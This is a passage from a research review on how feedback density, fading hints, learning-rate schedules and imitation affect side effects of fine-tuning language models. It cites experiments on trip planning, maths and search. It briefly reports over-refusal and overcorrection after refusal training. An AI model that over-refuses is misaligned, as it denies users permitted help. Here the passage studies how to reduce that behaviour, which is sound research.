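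| Reward | 1.5B: trips | 1.5B: questions | 3B: trips | 3B: questions | 7B: trips | 7B: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 30.7% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Credit for every check passed | 33.1% | 24.3% | 47.0% | 31.6% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Credit for each category passed in full | 30.1% | 25.6% | 48.2% | 34.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| All or nothing | 33.8% | 21.8% | 46.6% | 31.6% | 60.9% | 38.7% |
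| Faded from the densest to all or nothing | 34.9% | 16.9% | 49.9% | 35.0% | 57.0% | 41.1% |

The densest reward made the 7B model best at planning trips but lowered its score on the questions by 5.2 points. The sparsest reward lowered that score by 3.2 points, and the one in between did not lower it. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger loss to an overly dense reward, which doesn't explain the smaller one. In the smaller models, every reward improved scores on the questions.

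Fading the reward gave no consistent advantage either. It produced the best trip planners at the two smaller sizes and the worst at the largest. On the questions, it came last for the 1.5B model and first for the 3B model. Wu and colleagues suggest that small models need more guidance at first, which fits the trip results. Their question test comes closer to testing for overcorrection than a maths score does, but it would not detect a model that had become too cautious.

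### Fewer examples and fewer updates

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of training prompts for the 3B model. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts raised its success at planning trips from 37.5% to 49.9%. With 2,000 prompts, success rose only to 50.8%, while accuracy on the unrelated questions fell from 35.0% to 32.2%, which was still higher than before reinforcement learning.

This looks like harm from too much feedback, but the reward view also predicts it. Each run went through its prompts five times, so doubling the prompts also meant more optimisation. All the added prompts were about travel, so the result doesn't show what would have happened with 1,000 prompts of another kind.

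Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, reduced the number of updates more directly, but in image models. These models start from random noise and clean it up over many steps. Reinforcement learning usually applies the finished image's score to every step. Yan and colleagues argue that the early steps are too chaotic for this score to be informative, and that the late steps add little reward and encourage overfitting to small details. Their method trains only on the steps in between, on average from about step 5 to step 32.

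They added it to an existing method, DDPO, and measured how long training took to reach a fixed score on a model of human preferences. The time fell from 13.2 hours to 5.37 hours, and the diversity score of the images rose from 0.624 to 0.679. Diversity also improved with the three other training methods they tried. They compared the models at the same preference score, so the greater diversity doesn't come from stopping before the model had learned as much.

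This is good evidence that a developer can reduce side effects by leaving out some updates. The choice of updates also mattered, since training on a fixed range of steps worked less well than choosing the range for each prompt. But a language model has no obvious counterpart to the noisy early steps. The first token of a reply often determines whether the model refuses, so leaving out early tokens could remove the most useful part of a correction.

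### Withdrawing hints

Training with hints is the closest parallel to faded feedback in people. In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. A hint can make some attempts succeed, but users won't supply hints with their questions.

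Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Teach to Learn*, studied this with Qwen3-8B and maths problems. When all eight of the model's attempts failed, the model used the reference solution to write hints for itself and tried again. The researchers then varied how much the hinted attempts counted in training. These are the average scores on nine maths tests without hints:

| Training | Accuracy without hints |
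|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 47.6% |
| Hinted attempts always count fully | 45.0% |
| Their weight falls in a straight line | 48.3% |
| Their weight falls exponentially, in stages | 51.3% |
| Their weight falls as the model improves | 53.8% |

Constant help was worse than no help, and fading the help worked best when the schedule followed the model's progress. Wang and colleagues based the hints' weight on $p$, the share of problems the model never solved among those it did not solve every time. The weight is proportional to $p^5$, up to a maximum of 1. Ignoring the constant of proportionality, it falls from 0.59 when $p$ is 0.9 to 0.03 when $p$ is 0.5, so the hints lose most of their influence well before the model can solve everything.

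The timing of help mattered more than the amount. Without the adaptive weight, models given several hints per problem improved faster at first but then declined. With it, models given two or four hints had reached about 51% when a model given one hint had reached about 44%. Wang and colleagues also found that the gradients for solving problems with and without hints were often nearly at right angles, so learning to use a hint did little to help models solve problems without one.

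Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem in *LANG*, which trained models to solve maths problems in several languages. Constant hints raised the reward during training but lowered results without hints, and the replies became longer and more repetitive. Fan and colleagues gave the model a worked solution to start from, and shortened it over the first $T$ steps of training. The share of the solution shown at step $t$ was

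$$p_t = \tfrac12\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right).$$

This schedule withdraws hints slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. It worked better than a linear or exponential decline. The method also withdrew hints sooner for languages in which the model was already succeeding.

*QuestA* (2025) had reported a better result for hints, which let a model reach the same unaided performance in nearly half the training steps. According to Wang and colleagues, QuestA reduces its hints in two stages, whereas Fan and colleagues kept the hinted share fixed when they tested a version of it. That may explain why the results differ.

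Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, faded written instructions instead of hints. Their model answers questions by searching Wikipedia. During training, a controller sometimes added a message instructing it to stop searching or to search once more, and these messages became rarer and then ended. Tested without them, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 41.1% of questions correctly, compared with 30.3% for a model trained without any control. Fading the messages faster or slower gave worse results.

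These messages corrected both too much searching and too little. Afterwards, the model searched less on simple questions (1.6 times instead of 2.0) and more on questions that needed several facts (2.4 instead of 1.8). Forcing it to search once more before answering made its answers slightly worse, and removing its last search made them much worse. So the model had learned something about when to stop searching, as one would hope from corrections in both directions. However, Xiong and colleagues did not train a model on only one kind of message to see whether it would overcorrect.

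Feedback can also fade too soon. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) gradually reduced the weight of a reward for good reasoning. A linear decline was the worst schedule tested, lowering accuracy by an average of 2.35 points, apparently because the reward lost its influence too early.

The hint experiments are the strongest support for the guidance hypothesis in this research on models. Constant help improved performance during practice but harmed unaided performance, much as it does in people. *Skill-Adaptive Ghost Instructors* (2026) found that people learning piano in virtual reality retained more when the guidance faded. But a model can come to depend on a hint because the hint is part of the prompt. An ordinary correction leaves nothing in the prompt for the developer to withdraw. The results give developers a reason to fade hints and reviewers' comments, but not to use fewer examples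 of refusals. The experiments also measured only performance on the tasks.

### Learning-rate decay

Most training already includes a kind of fading, because developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, so early examples move the weights much more than late ones. Two common schedules are a linear decrease to zero and the same cosine curve that Fan and colleagues used for hints. With the linear schedule, the first tenth of the steps accounts for 19% of the learning rate summed over the run, and the last tenth accounts for 1%.

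Learning-rate decay protects a model from noise, for the reason given in the earlier arithmetic about correcting random errors, but it protects much less against biased corrections. In the earlier example of a biased scorer, 500 corrections that each removed 1% of the apparent error took the learner over 99% of the way to the wrong aim. If the fraction removed falls steadily from 1% to zero over the 500 corrections, the learner still goes about 92% of the way. If it falls from 1% to zero over 1,000 corrections, the learner again goes over 99% of the way.

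The learning rate schedule also affects corrections that arrive one after another. Refusals added at the end of a run have little effect because the learning rate is low by then. If the developer starts a new run for each fault, the learning rate goes back up every time, so the latest correction always gets large steps. Like the results on model editing, this is a reason to train on the corrections together.

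### Imitation and the model's own outputs

If SFT has more side effects than reinforcement learning, the cause could be its token-by-token feedback or the text it trains on. SFT usually uses replies written by people or another model, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own replies.

The difference can matter because a model may have to change much more to imitate someone else's reply than to choose among its own. Suppose a model already gives an acceptable reply 20% of the time. It could become perfect by keeping those replies in their old proportions and dropping the rest. The KL distance from the original model would be

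$$-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.6.$$

Now suppose the developer supplies one acceptable reply of 100 tokens, and the original model gives each token a probability of 70%. A model that always produced exactly this reply would be at a distance of $-100\ln 0.7 \approx 36$ from the original. Most of that change would be in wording unrelated to the fault. Real fine-tuning stops well short of perfect imitation, and reinforcement learning won't necessarily find the nearest solution, but the example shows how a small correction can change the model a lot.

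Fan and colleagues' results include a comparison of this kind. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer in the language of the question, on two multilingual maths tests:

| Training | MMATH | PolyMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 12.7% |
| Imitating prepared solutions | 17.4% | 4.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers | 3.3% | 12.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, also rewarding the right language | 26.3% | 13.9% |

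Imitation improved performance on one test and seriously hurt performance on the other, while reinforcement learning with the fuller reward helped on both. But imitation doesn't always harm a model's existing abilities. Before reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 1,200 trips planned by another model. That raised the 7B model's accuracy on the unrelated questions from 18.1% to 41.9%, probably because the examples also taught it to use search tools.

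A fairer test of density would keep the source of the text the same. Rejection sampling, one of the baselines that Xiong and colleagues list, comes close. The model makes several attempts and then imitates the successful ones, so it gets feedback on every token of its own writing. After rejection sampling, the 7B model answered 34.8% of questions correctly, compared with 38.5% after reinforcement learning with a score for the final answer. The 3B model answered 26.5% and 32.5% correctly. The sparser feedback did better, but reinforcement learning also lets a model learn from its failures and practise on new attempts as it improves.

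A stronger model could also score every token the student writes, which would combine dense feedback with the student's own text. If this caused as much overcorrection as ordinary imitation, the density of the feedback would be the likelier cause. If it caused much less, the likelier cause would be the mismatch between the target replies and the student's own writing.

In one of the earlier experiments on refusals, Si and colleagues added reflections to the refusals. Models trained on GPT-4's reflections over-refused less than models trained on their own, so any harm from the mismatch was smaller than the benefit of GPT-4's text, which may have explained the requests better.

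Training on a model's own outputs doesn't guarantee that its other abilities survive, either. When Fan and colleagues rewarded only right answers and the proper format, Qwen2.5-7B drifted into English, and its score on a multilingual test of general knowledge fell from 35.9% to 21.0%. When they also rewarded replies in the right language, the score rose to 39.9%. The model was learning from its own replies in both cases, and the difference came from the reward.
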